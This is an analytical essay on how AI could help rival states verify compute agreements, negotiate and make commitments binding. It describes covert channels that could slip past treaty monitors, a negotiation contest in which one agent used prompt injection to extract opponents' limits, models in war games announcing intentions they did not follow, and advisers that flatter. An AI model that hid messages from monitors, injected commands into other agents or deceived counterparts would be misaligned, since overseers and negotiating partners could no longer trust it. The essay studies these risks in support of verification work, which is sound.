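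If China can't produce matching data, it has failed the check. If the second run gives a different answer, the record may be false or a machine may have made a mistake, so the parties have to investigate. They also investigate if the clusters disagree, and no verdict is released. An American machine could be rigged to disagree as a way to leak one bit of information, so the parties need to agree on how many disagreements they will tolerate.

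The second run has to match the first exactly. That is difficult because AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Cankaya argues that exact repetition is possible if the operator records the type of chip, the software, the division of work among the chips and the number of requests they processed together.

Ordinary network traffic also contains fields that computers fill with arbitrary numbers, where a cheat could hide messages. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway that overwrites these fields with random numbers. Each side contributes a number and commits to it before seeing the other's, so neither can choose the outcome. They expect a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months, but the complete scheme still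 needs engineering tests and determined attempts to break it.

The Glass Perimeter relies mostly on glass, guards and arithmetic. AI would be used in the sealed room to help judge what a computation was for. Cankaya cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a Claude model used measurements such as power use, memory and temperature to judge whether a machine was training or serving a model. AI auditors would matter more under a treaty that banned particular uses of AI than under one that only required states to declare large runs.

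### What a clean sample proves

Checking everything would be far too expensive, so the scheme relies on random samples. Suppose a share *p* of the traffic is in breach of the agreement. One random check misses the breach with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest share that could plausibly escape, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

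Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* clean checks, the inspectors can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than 3/*n* of the traffic is in breach. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, so 300 clean checks give the same limit at a large site as at a small one.

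The share can still amount to a large number. The last column below shows the rule applied to Cankaya's example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles about 17 billion requests a day.

| Clean random checks in a day | Share in breach that they rule out, with 95% confidence | Requests a day that could still be in breach |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 2.95% | about 500 million |
| 300 | above 0.99% | about 170 million |
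| 1,000 | above 0.30% | about 50 million |
| 10,000 | above 0.03% | about 5 million |

Five million answers from an undeclared model could help a weapons programme a great deal, and a few thousand might be enough. Cankaya replies that a treaty member has to avoid detection every time it cheats, because being caught once exposes it. That risk deters a state that needs to cheat often, but it is a much weaker deterrent to one that needs to cheat only briefly, because 10,000 checks a day on this fleet examine one request in 1.7 million.

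The rule also assumes that a check detects every breach it lands on. If the auditor detects only half of them, the bound doubles, and 300 clean checks rule out only shares above 2%. With false alarms, even an honest state's sample would not be clean. Cankaya warns that a cheating party could then pass off real violations as malfunctions. He wants the parties to learn the system's usual errors through testing and to agree beforehand on how they would investigate.

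Training is harder to monitor than use, which is a serious limitation because Daley's agreement is about training. A model that answers questions sends out a steady stream of text that inspectors can sample and reproduce, but a training run can occupy 100,000 chips for a month and send out almost nothing until someone copies the finished model. The run would be a large share of the work and a tiny share of the outgoing traffic, so inspectors would learn little about it from the 3/*n* rule unless they sampled chip-hours instead of traffic.

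Cankaya and colleagues' gateway is meant to stop the results of secret computation from leaving, but they acknowledge that it doesn't directly prevent the computation. To watch training, inspectors would have to tap the links between chips, which carry much more data. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that such taps would add roughly 0.2–1.5% to the initial cost of a data centre, and would probably have to sample the traffic because capturing it all is impractical.

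To avoid some of this work, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could divide chips that only serve customers into small groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could still carry text, but not the data that groups must exchange to train a large model together. Inspectors would then need to monitor training in detail only at sites that declare that they train models.

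### Undeclared sites and the view from orbit

Taps can't detect a run in a building that the inspectors don't know about. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the online version of Cankaya's draft, objected that the scheme fails if a government and its companies can build secret data centres. The reply was that the problem is important but outside the draft's scope, because it is more political than technical. With the figures used above, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about nine and a half months.

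Satellites are an obvious way to look for such sites, and they are now central to a related debate about nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and Russia opposes intrusive inspections. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes replacing inspectors for now with "cooperative technical means". Each state would help the other monitor it by satellite, for instance by opening selected missile silos as a satellite passes overhead or painting identifying codes on its bombers.

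AI would do the routine searching. Radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud, and an algorithm would find, classify and count the aircraft in them. When the weather cleared, the system would direct sharper optical satellites to read the codes. Morić and Korda illustrate the method with radar images of Russia's Dyagilevo air base, in which AI detected and classified planes and helicopters.

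Morić and Korda acknowledge that commercial satellite images may not be sharp enough to show whether an open silo contains a missile, and that a satellite could count the re-entry vehicles on a missile but couldn't tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy. They expect a lower chance of detecting violations than with inspectors on the ground, at least at first, though they think the gap could narrow as observers learn each site's normal patterns. In support of their proposal, they note that in January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, the United States could still judge with high confidence that Russia had not gone far beyond the treaty's limits.

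Satellites can reveal large construction projects. In 2021 open-source researchers found 320 new missile silos in China, as Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky*. A big new data centre with its own power supply would also be hard to hide. But unlike a silo, which has one purpose, a data centre looks the same from above whether it trains a forbidden model or stores photographs. A state could also spread its chips among ordinary buildings. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

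Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips from the factory, because few companies make them and better distributed training lets many small sites do the work of one large one. Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in a chip's reply limits how far it can be from the server. This check would fail if someone extracted a chip's secret key and used it to answer from elsewhere. Tracking future production also wouldn't find chips that were already missing when the agreement began.

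### What states could use now

Baker and colleagues suggest combining six largely independent layers of verification. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep protected records of their own work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
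| Network taps | Devices capture data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much work the chips did, and trusted computers re-run samples | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
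| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and interception | Uncertain results that others find hard to check |

The monitoring layers are less independent when a state hides a whole site, because the site has no taps or sensors and the government can choose its staff for their loyalty. Inspectors would then depend on intelligence, chip tracking and the chance that someone reveals the site.

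The layers that rely on people are the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues outline plausible answers to every technical obstacle they identified, but expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research advances substantially. Scher and Thiergart find that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of work, but they are still fairly hopeful about an early agreement because inspectors with enough physical access can often substitute for the missing technology.

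In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements. They think states could verify rules for data centres within a few years with a serious effort. One version would need specialised devices in each data centre and a separate facility, checked by both sides, where computers could examine secret records. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, because states would resist giving the necessary access.

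The lead author, Harack, later distinguished between commercial and military secrets in *AI Verification* (2026). He cites a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties inspected a program together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks companies and regulators could use this approach widely today, but he wouldn't rely on current sealed hardware to withstand the United States or China.

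The three overviews broadly agree, but they are not independent. Miles Brundage contributed to both the Baker and Oxford studies, and Aaron Scher is also among the Oxford authors. The overviews' estimates are expert judgements about systems that mostly don't exist yet.

### Better monitoring can also mean better spying

Even a monitoring system that worked perfectly might make states less willing to sign, because the access a rival needs to verify compliance can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. Daley takes this argument from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who say arms control is rare because of this trade-off between transparency and security.

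The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In work that Daley cites, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is easy to recognise from a distance. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so an inspector has to come inside and may see trade secrets unrelated to weapons. A data centre is as easy to recognise as a silo, but checking what it is used for can expose secrets, as it can with a fermenter. To confirm the size of a training run, inspectors might need to know how the chips are connected and how busy they are. From that they could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work.

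Many people hope that AI will let inspectors gain more assurance from less access. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) criticises research on new verification technology for focusing almost entirely on that benefit. Software that detects a forbidden training run can also find secrets in harmless-looking reports. According to Daley, a series of compliance reports might reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and published papers. The inspected state must also worry about what future AI will find in data its rival has stored.

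Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to the inspected state, and it would lose 8 in secrets by handing over the required records, so it signs. If better analysis reveals more secrets from the same records and raises the loss to 12, the state will refuse. But if the better analysis also lets the other side reach the same confidence with half as many records, the loss might fall to 6, and the state is better off than before. The effect of stronger AI therefore depends on whether the parties share less data as their tools improve, which they can't do for data they have already handed over.

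Daley fears a cycle in which states that worry about spying restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. No AI agreement of this kind exists to test his argument, but a Cold War dispute shows how the standard for verification can become an obstacle to agreement.

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some on-site inspections seemed necessary. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, while the United States asked for seven. Daley explains that each government based its number on how much uncertainty it was prepared to accept, not on the science. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed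 later that year did not ban underground tests.

Governments face the same choice with the 3/*n* rule. Under it, 300 checks rule out breaches above 1% and 10,000 rule out breaches above 0.03%, but governments must still decide which is adequate. Experience with other treaties suggests that politics will strongly influence that decision. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the strength of verification in 31 arms control agreements on a scale from 0 to 100. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, compared with 57 for New START. Wan and colleagues attribute such differences to the political conditions of the negotiations. The exact scores depend on weights they chose, though the gap between those two treaties is wide.

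Daley's main answer to the spying problem is "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the fact that matters for compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The Glass Perimeter tries to do this by releasing only fingerprints and short verdicts, though the number of fingerprints could still show how busy a site is. Daley thinks no one has shown that any such system could withstand a hostile state. Filters also can't limit what intelligence services learn from other sources.

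He also recommends that the two sides test monitoring systems together before they settle their negotiating positions. Joint tests could measure what a system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Speed matters because an alarm comes too late if someone has already trained and copied the model. Shared results would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection whenever agreement came close, though the two sides would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

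One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too fast to repeat that process at the same pace, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially. Some unofficial cooperation has already begun. In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which draws on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify together.

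## Finding agreements: AI advisers, delegates and mediators

Rivals who can check each other's compliance still need an agreement. AI could play three roles in helping them reach one. An adviser helps one negotiator prepare and weigh offers, but a human still conducts the negotiation. A delegate negotiates on behalf of its principal, the person or body it represents. A mediator works for all the parties.

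### What each role would do

Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation combines delegates with a mediator. Each party tells its delegate frankly what it wants. The delegate reads the background documents, asks about anything unclear and builds a model of the party's preferences. It then negotiates through the mediator, consulting the party only when a question is important and it can't confidently predict the answer. The mediator can hear secrets from every side without passing them on, and searches for a deal that all sides would approve. Each party then receives a proposal with an analysis of the trade-offs and of why it would be hard to get more.

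Delegates would save the most time in negotiations with many issues. Suppose two AI companies disagree about how long to test their models and how much to publish about the tests. For the first company, getting its way on testing time is worth 8 points and getting its way on publication is worth 2. For the second company, the values are reversed. Each company gets 5 points if they split the difference on both issues, but 8 if each gets its way on the issue it cares about more.

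Human negotiators make such trades too, but ten issues with three options each allow 59,049 packages. A delegate that knew its principal's preferences could score them all. 80,000 Hours imagines tools that would quickly simulate thousands of hours of negotiation before making a proposal.

A mediator could also help parties who are afraid to reveal their position. A company that admits it would accept a six-month delay can expect its rival to demand all six months. Both sides therefore hide their limits and may miss an acceptable deal. A mediator in a sealed environment could take both limits in confidence and announce only whether they overlap. As with an AI auditor, even a yes-or-no answer reveals a little, so the mediator would have to stop a party from repeatedly submitting different limits.

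Advisers are the easiest to introduce because the other side doesn't have to agree to their use. They can save a negotiator a lot of work, but they can't tell whether the other side's undisclosed limit would allow a deal.

### A limit that no mediator can remove

Even if a mediator never leaks a secret, the parties have a reason to lie to it. A seller who overstates the lowest price they would accept may be paid more. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this problem has no complete solution. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them, and who can't be sure in advance that a trade would benefit them both. If either may walk away and nobody subsidises the deal, no procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

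In the standard example, the buyer's value *v* and the seller's value *c* are independent, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A trade produces a gain of *v* − *c*. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be 1/6, counting cases without a trade as zero.

A mediator can remove the incentive to lie by ensuring that neither party's price depends on its own report. Suppose the mediator approves a trade whenever the buyer's reported value *v* exceeds the seller's reported cost *c* by at least some gap *g*. It charges the buyer *c* + *g*, the lowest value at which the buyer would still have got the item, and pays the seller *v* − *g*, the highest cost at which the seller would still have sold. A party that lies can't improve its own price, and can only lose a good trade or commit itself to a bad one.

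The difficulty is that the mediator pays out *v* − *g* and takes in *c* + *g*, so each trade costs it *v* − *c* − 2*g*. If *g* is zero, every worthwhile trade goes ahead, but the mediator loses the entire gain each time. Someone would have to provide a subsidy as large as the benefit. With a larger gap, the mediator makes money when the two values are close and loses money when they are far apart. Its average loss over all pairs of values works out as

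(1 − *g*)² × (1 − 4*g*) / 6

which is zero when *g* is 1/4. The best rule that pays for itself therefore allows a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This blocks 7 out of every 16 worthwhile trades. They are the ones with the least to gain, so the average gain falls only from 1/6 to 9/64, which is about 84% of the maximum.

A cleverer AI mediator can't raise that figure, because the loss comes from the parties' incentives. Two people can reach the same limit without a mediator if each writes down a price and they split the difference, provided the seller overstates and the buyer understates by the right amount. A seller who values the item at 0.50 would then ask for about 0.58, and a buyer who values it at 0.70 would offer about 0.55, so they wouldn't trade and would miss a gain of 0.20.

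Verified information can change the result. If an AI auditor confirmed the seller's value from its records, the mediator could set the price just above that value, and the buyer would accept whenever it stood to gain. But the seller would get almost none of the benefit, so it would have little reason to volunteer for the audit. If both parties accepted an audit, the mediator could divide the gain between them. Audits can verify a company's costs or how many chips it owns, but probably not how much a government would sacrifice to get its way.

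The theorem also concerns a single deal. If the same parties have fifty deals to settle, a mediator can consider them together, and a buyer who claims to place a low value on every purchase will not be believable.

The problem is also smaller when everyone knows that some deal would be better than none. In the earlier example of a dispute over a prize worth 100, the first side had a 60% chance of winning a fight. If both sides accept that figure and both would lose something by fighting, a 60–40 split is better for each than a fight. This is true whatever their private costs are, so neither has to reveal them. The problem returns when the parties disagree about the odds, as rivals in AI well might.

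### What happened when delegates bargained with each other

Companies already use AI delegates for some routine deals. In 2022 Walmart adopted a system from the firm Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not feasibly handle one by one. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition held to study how such delegates behave. In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and took part in about 120,000 negotiations with one another. In one scenario they haggled over the price of a chair. In the other two, a landlord negotiated with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate, and both scenarios let the agents trade concessions on several issues.

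Vaccaro and colleagues had another model rate each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals, and in the scenarios with several issues they earned more points overall. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, they earned less than colder agents. Dominant agents got more from each deal for themselves but created less value for the two sides together. A principal who looked only at the terms of completed deals would therefore underestimate a warm delegate.

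The agent that claimed the most for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. It then pressed them whenever their offers fell short of what they had revealed they would accept. The other agents rated their dealings with it among the worst 4% in the competition.

The overall winner prepared at length before each negotiation and had safeguards to stop opponents from reading its plans. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for the value it created and the 93rd for the value it claimed.

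The injection attack is a serious problem for Forethought's sketch, in which the principal tells its delegate everything, because a delegate that knows its principal's true limit can be tricked into revealing it. Current models may resist such tricks better than GPT-4o-mini did, but a hostile state would try harder than the entrants in a competition. Because every agent used the same model, the results don't show what happens when a stronger delegate meets a weaker one. The competition also had no negotiations between two humans, so it can't show whether AI delegates find better deals than people do.

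### Whether AI advice calms a crisis

The known government uses of AI in diplomacy are trials. WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* mentions experiments at the US Defense and State departments and British work on using AI to plan negotiation scenarios. Researchers are also testing whether AI could draft peace agreements or monitor ceasefires. Benjamin Jensen, who directs the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, thinks the practical use of AI in foreign policy decisions is at a very early stage.

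*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models recommend to governments. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about crises, interventions, cooperation and alliances. Varying the countries in these scenarios produced 66,473 questions, which seven models answered. Some models were much more aggressive than others. According to CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, Qwen2 picked the escalatory option almost 45% of the time, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so significantly less often. The models also tended to recommend less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

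*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. The researchers varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to every model five times. In crises, each model recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in between 8% and 23% of its answers. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended use less than 2% of the time. The average rate was 31% when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of the differences between countries may reflect real differences in military doctrine.

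These results are less alarming than an earlier account of the research. Before a Trump–Xi summit in May, CSIS reported that DeepSeek had recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time, and that DeepSeek and Qwen were significantly more likely than other models to advise states to acquire them. In the August paper, all eight models advised against acquiring nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time, with no significant differences between them.

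The benchmark also tested whether models would advise states to cooperate with arms control agreements, which is closer to the advice that rivals in an AI race would need. GLM and Gemini advised against cooperation about 70% of the time, while ERNIE and GPT favoured it in more than half of their answers. The format probably makes the models look more opposed to cooperation than they are, because they could only choose between cooperating and refusing. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a few of the questions and let the models reject both options, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which is often the sensible advice in a trust dilemma.

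Models may behave differently when they make the decisions themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved some concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of their choices. When one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

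GPT-5.2 was cautious in the open-ended games and lost all four that it played against other models, but in games with a deadline it escalated sharply and won six out of eight. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Real crises and negotiations often have deadlines, and an adviser that seems restrained in tests without a deadline could become aggressive as one approaches.

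Payne's models commanded states in games that always ended with a winner and a loser, so the games are a poor test of whether a model can find a settlement that suits both sides. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with students at American universities who had taken part in exercises about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. The models received the same briefings and choices as the students. They chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second.

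All six models chose harsher actions in the second round, while the students escalated only moderately. Yet the models' explanations were mostly about stability, coordination and reducing risk. An official who read only the explanations might think the advice was milder than it was.

### Advisers that flatter

An adviser can also do harm by telling its principal what they want to hear. People tend to like advice that agrees with them, so a system that learns from their approval may learn to flatter. Forethought considers it an unsolved problem to make AI serve a person's best interests instead of their short-term gratification.

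In the dispute over the prize, flattering advisers could turn a possible settlement into a fight. Suppose each side's adviser overstates its chances by 15 percentage points, and a fight would cost each side 10 points. The first side thinks it has a 75% chance instead of 60%, so it will accept no less than 65. The second thinks it has a 55% chance instead of 40%, so it will accept no less than 45. Together they demand 110 points of a prize worth 100, so no division can satisfy them both. The bargaining range disappears whenever the two exaggerations add up to more than the combined costs of the fight, which are 20 points here.

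Even a model that doesn't flatter can give leaders the advice they want to hear, because its answers vary from run to run. In the nuclear benchmark, all five runs of the same crisis prompt gave the same answer only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An aide who wanted support for a particular policy could often get it by asking again.

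One precaution would be to ask the same question with the countries' names swapped, much as Jensen and colleagues did, and see whether the advice changes. Another would be to require that the question be asked several times and that the leader see all the answers. Both take little effort, but they work only if the leader wants to hear bad news.

### From citizens' groups to states

Mediators can have a similar weakness if their designers train them to win approval. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help people find common ground on political questions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five.

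Each member of a group first wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used those predictions to simulate an election. The group ranked the leading statements and criticised the winner in private. The system then wrote new versions that took the criticisms into account, and the group voted again.

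To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 more groups and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and were promised a bonus each time the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. Outside judges rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional.

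The members' views also moved closer together after they used the machine, which didn't happen when people only read one another's opinions. A further trial with a representative sample of the British public produced similar effects.

Some critics object to the goal itself. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* by Palomo Hernández examines what idea of democracy is built into the machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises his argument that choices such as the training data and the method of counting votes favour one view of what deliberation is for. It also describes Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. A common theme is that approval alone is a poor measure of good deliberation, because people must also be able to trace and contest how the system represents them. The parties to a treaty, for example,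 may all approve a vague sentence because each reads it differently, and then accuse one another of cheating.

People may also be reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which participants were less willing to join deliberations run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology. The study didn't show participants what an AI mediator could produce.

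Participants in these experiments had little to gain by misstating their opinions, and Tessler and colleagues name good faith as a condition for using the system fairly. In bargaining between states, a government that expects a mediator to move toward its stated position has a reason to exaggerate. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note that systems which weigh the strength of people's preferences may reward those who overstate them. The Habermas Machine limits this problem by counting rankings instead. But after the round of criticism, it gave minority views more than their proportional weight, so a delegation that knew this might object to every draft.

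The participants were also free to change their minds, while diplomats have instructions from their governments. A statement could win without satisfying everyone, whereas a treaty needs the consent of every state it would bind. And nobody in the experiments had to pay for what the group decided or carry it out. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an AI mediator could settle who bears the burdens of an agreement.

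They are more relevant to drafting. If thirty countries broadly agree on what they want, a similar system could collect their objections and suggest a common text far faster than a human secretariat. The Habermas Machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. But as *Habermolt* (2026) points out, a faster mediator doesn't reduce the participants' work, because they must still read and respond to each draft. *Habermolt* proposes AI representatives to do this for them. For a treaty, officials at home might still have to approve every important change, which would leave much of the delay in place.

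## Making promises binding: AI as enforcer and commitment device

A state that could gain by breaking an agreement needs a reason to keep it, even if a mediator has found terms that both sides prefer to a fight and inspectors can report violations. AI might provide that reason by showing each side in advance how the other's systems will act, or by punishing violations automatically. This would be most useful to rivals whose relative strength is changing, because both can see that the side gaining strength will later want better terms.

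### When one side is about to grow stronger

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100. The declining side has a 60% chance of winning a fight this year but only a 30% chance next year. A fight in either year costs each side 10.

| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fighting to the declining side | 60 − 10 = 50 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Value of fighting to the rising side | 40 − 10 = 30 | 70 − 10 = 60 |
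| Shares for the declining side that both prefer to a fight | 50 to 70 | 20 to 40 |

Both sides would do better with a 55 to 45 split in the declining side's favor than by fighting this year. But next year the rising side could get 60 by fighting, so it would concede at most 40. It might even demand 80, since the declining side would accept 20 rather than fight. The declining side foresees this and attacks now for 50, although it would have preferred a split that gave it slightly more than 50 if something could have held its rival to it.

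Neither side is hiding anything or misjudging the odds, so better information would not help. Fearon points out that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had little reason to keep the promise. Fearon thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he doubts it caused the war by itself.

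*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) derives a general condition for this kind of failure. Bargaining breaks down if one side's expected payoff from fighting rises from one period to the next by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example, the rising side's expected payoff from fighting goes up by 30 and the saving is only 20. If the declining side's chance of winning fell only to 45%, peace would be possible, because the rising side would still rather concede 50 next year than fight.

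The speed of the shift matters too. During a slow shift, the rising side can offer the declining side generous terms in the early years to make up for worse ones later. A shift that takes only a year leaves little time for that.

### Why AI could make the shift larger

Rapid AI progress could change the balance of power much faster than ordinary economic growth does. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation. They suggest that a country that alone had it might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors did the Aztecs. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates that such a country would be more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that other states could no longer constrain it. It could then ignore any treaty it had signed.

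That estimate is a personal judgement, and others are more sceptical. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. They also doubt that a state would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, particularly if its leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. But leaders might take the risk if they could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Fear of a decisive shift could cause a war even if the shift would never have happened.

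Patell and Guest explain why the usual ways of reassuring a rival would work poorly here. A government can spend money to show good faith, but an aggressive government would spend it too, since it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is dominant. A public promise puts a government's reputation at stake, but voters may not punish leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state may not care what other states think. New leaders may also take over, or the current ones may change their minds once they have overwhelming power.

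Patell and Guest think collateral is more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. It would forfeit them if it broke its commitments. In the example above, the rising side could increase its share from 45 to 80 by breaking a 55–45 split, so the collateral would have to be worth more than 35 to it. The deposit might have to be much larger if powerful AI made the country richer, and Patell and Guest suggest that it could grow with the economy. A dominant state might also seize the chips back, unless their holder destroyed them first.

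### Agents whose rules the other side can read

A state could also try to show how its AI will act before it acts. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's code. In the race game from the opening section, mutual restraint earns each developer 3, a mutual race earns each 1, and a lone racer earns 5 while the other gets 0. Suppose both developers submit this program:

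*If the other program is an exact copy of this one, hold back. Otherwise, race.*

The two programs match, so both hold back and each developer earns 3. If one developer substitutes a program that races, the other's program detects the difference and races too, so the developer who cheated earns only 1. Neither developer can do better by changing only its own program. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. It makes restraint stable in a single round, without later retaliation.

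The program is very fragile, though. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding even an irrelevant comment to one copy would stop the programs from cooperating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses programs that respond to the other program's behavior rather than its code. One such program holds back unconditionally in, say, 5% of cases. In the rest, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, they simulate each other in a chain until one holds back unconditionally, and then all the others in the chain do too. Against one of these programs, a program that always races gets 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, so its owner would have done better to hold back.

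This method works even when the other program's code is hard to interpret. But in the simple version, adding a third party means each program must simulate two others. Each of those simulations usually starts two more, so the number of simulations can grow without end. A treaty among thirty states would therefore need something better than the simple version.

Language models can already read simple strategies written as code fairly well. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) collected 239 programs for a repeated game with the same payoffs as the race. Models had to predict from the code alone whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled.

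How accurate the predictions need to be depends on the stakes. Suppose each side holds back only if it predicts that the other will, and its predictions are right with probability *a*. Holding back earns 3*a* on average, and racing earns 5(1 − *a*) + *a*, or 5 − 4*a*. Holding back is therefore better once *a* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. But if racing alone were worth 50 instead of 5, as it might be for a country expecting permanent dominance, the predictions would have to be right more than 96% of the time. A rival would also write its code to mislead, which most of the programs in the test were not designed to do.

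Readable programs make cooperation possible, but they don't ensure that cooperative agents outcompete others. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had AI agents write programs to play against each other over ten rounds. They told some agents to cooperate without deception, some to deceive where it helped, and some to earn as much as possible. When they modelled long-run competition in the repeated race-type game, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a coin-collecting game, the purely self-interested agents displaced both.

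Real AI agents are also much harder to read than these programs, because their behaviour depends on billions of trained parameters. And a program can commit a state only to decisions the state has really handed over to it. A government could show its rival a peaceful agent and then use another system, or order its generals to attack.

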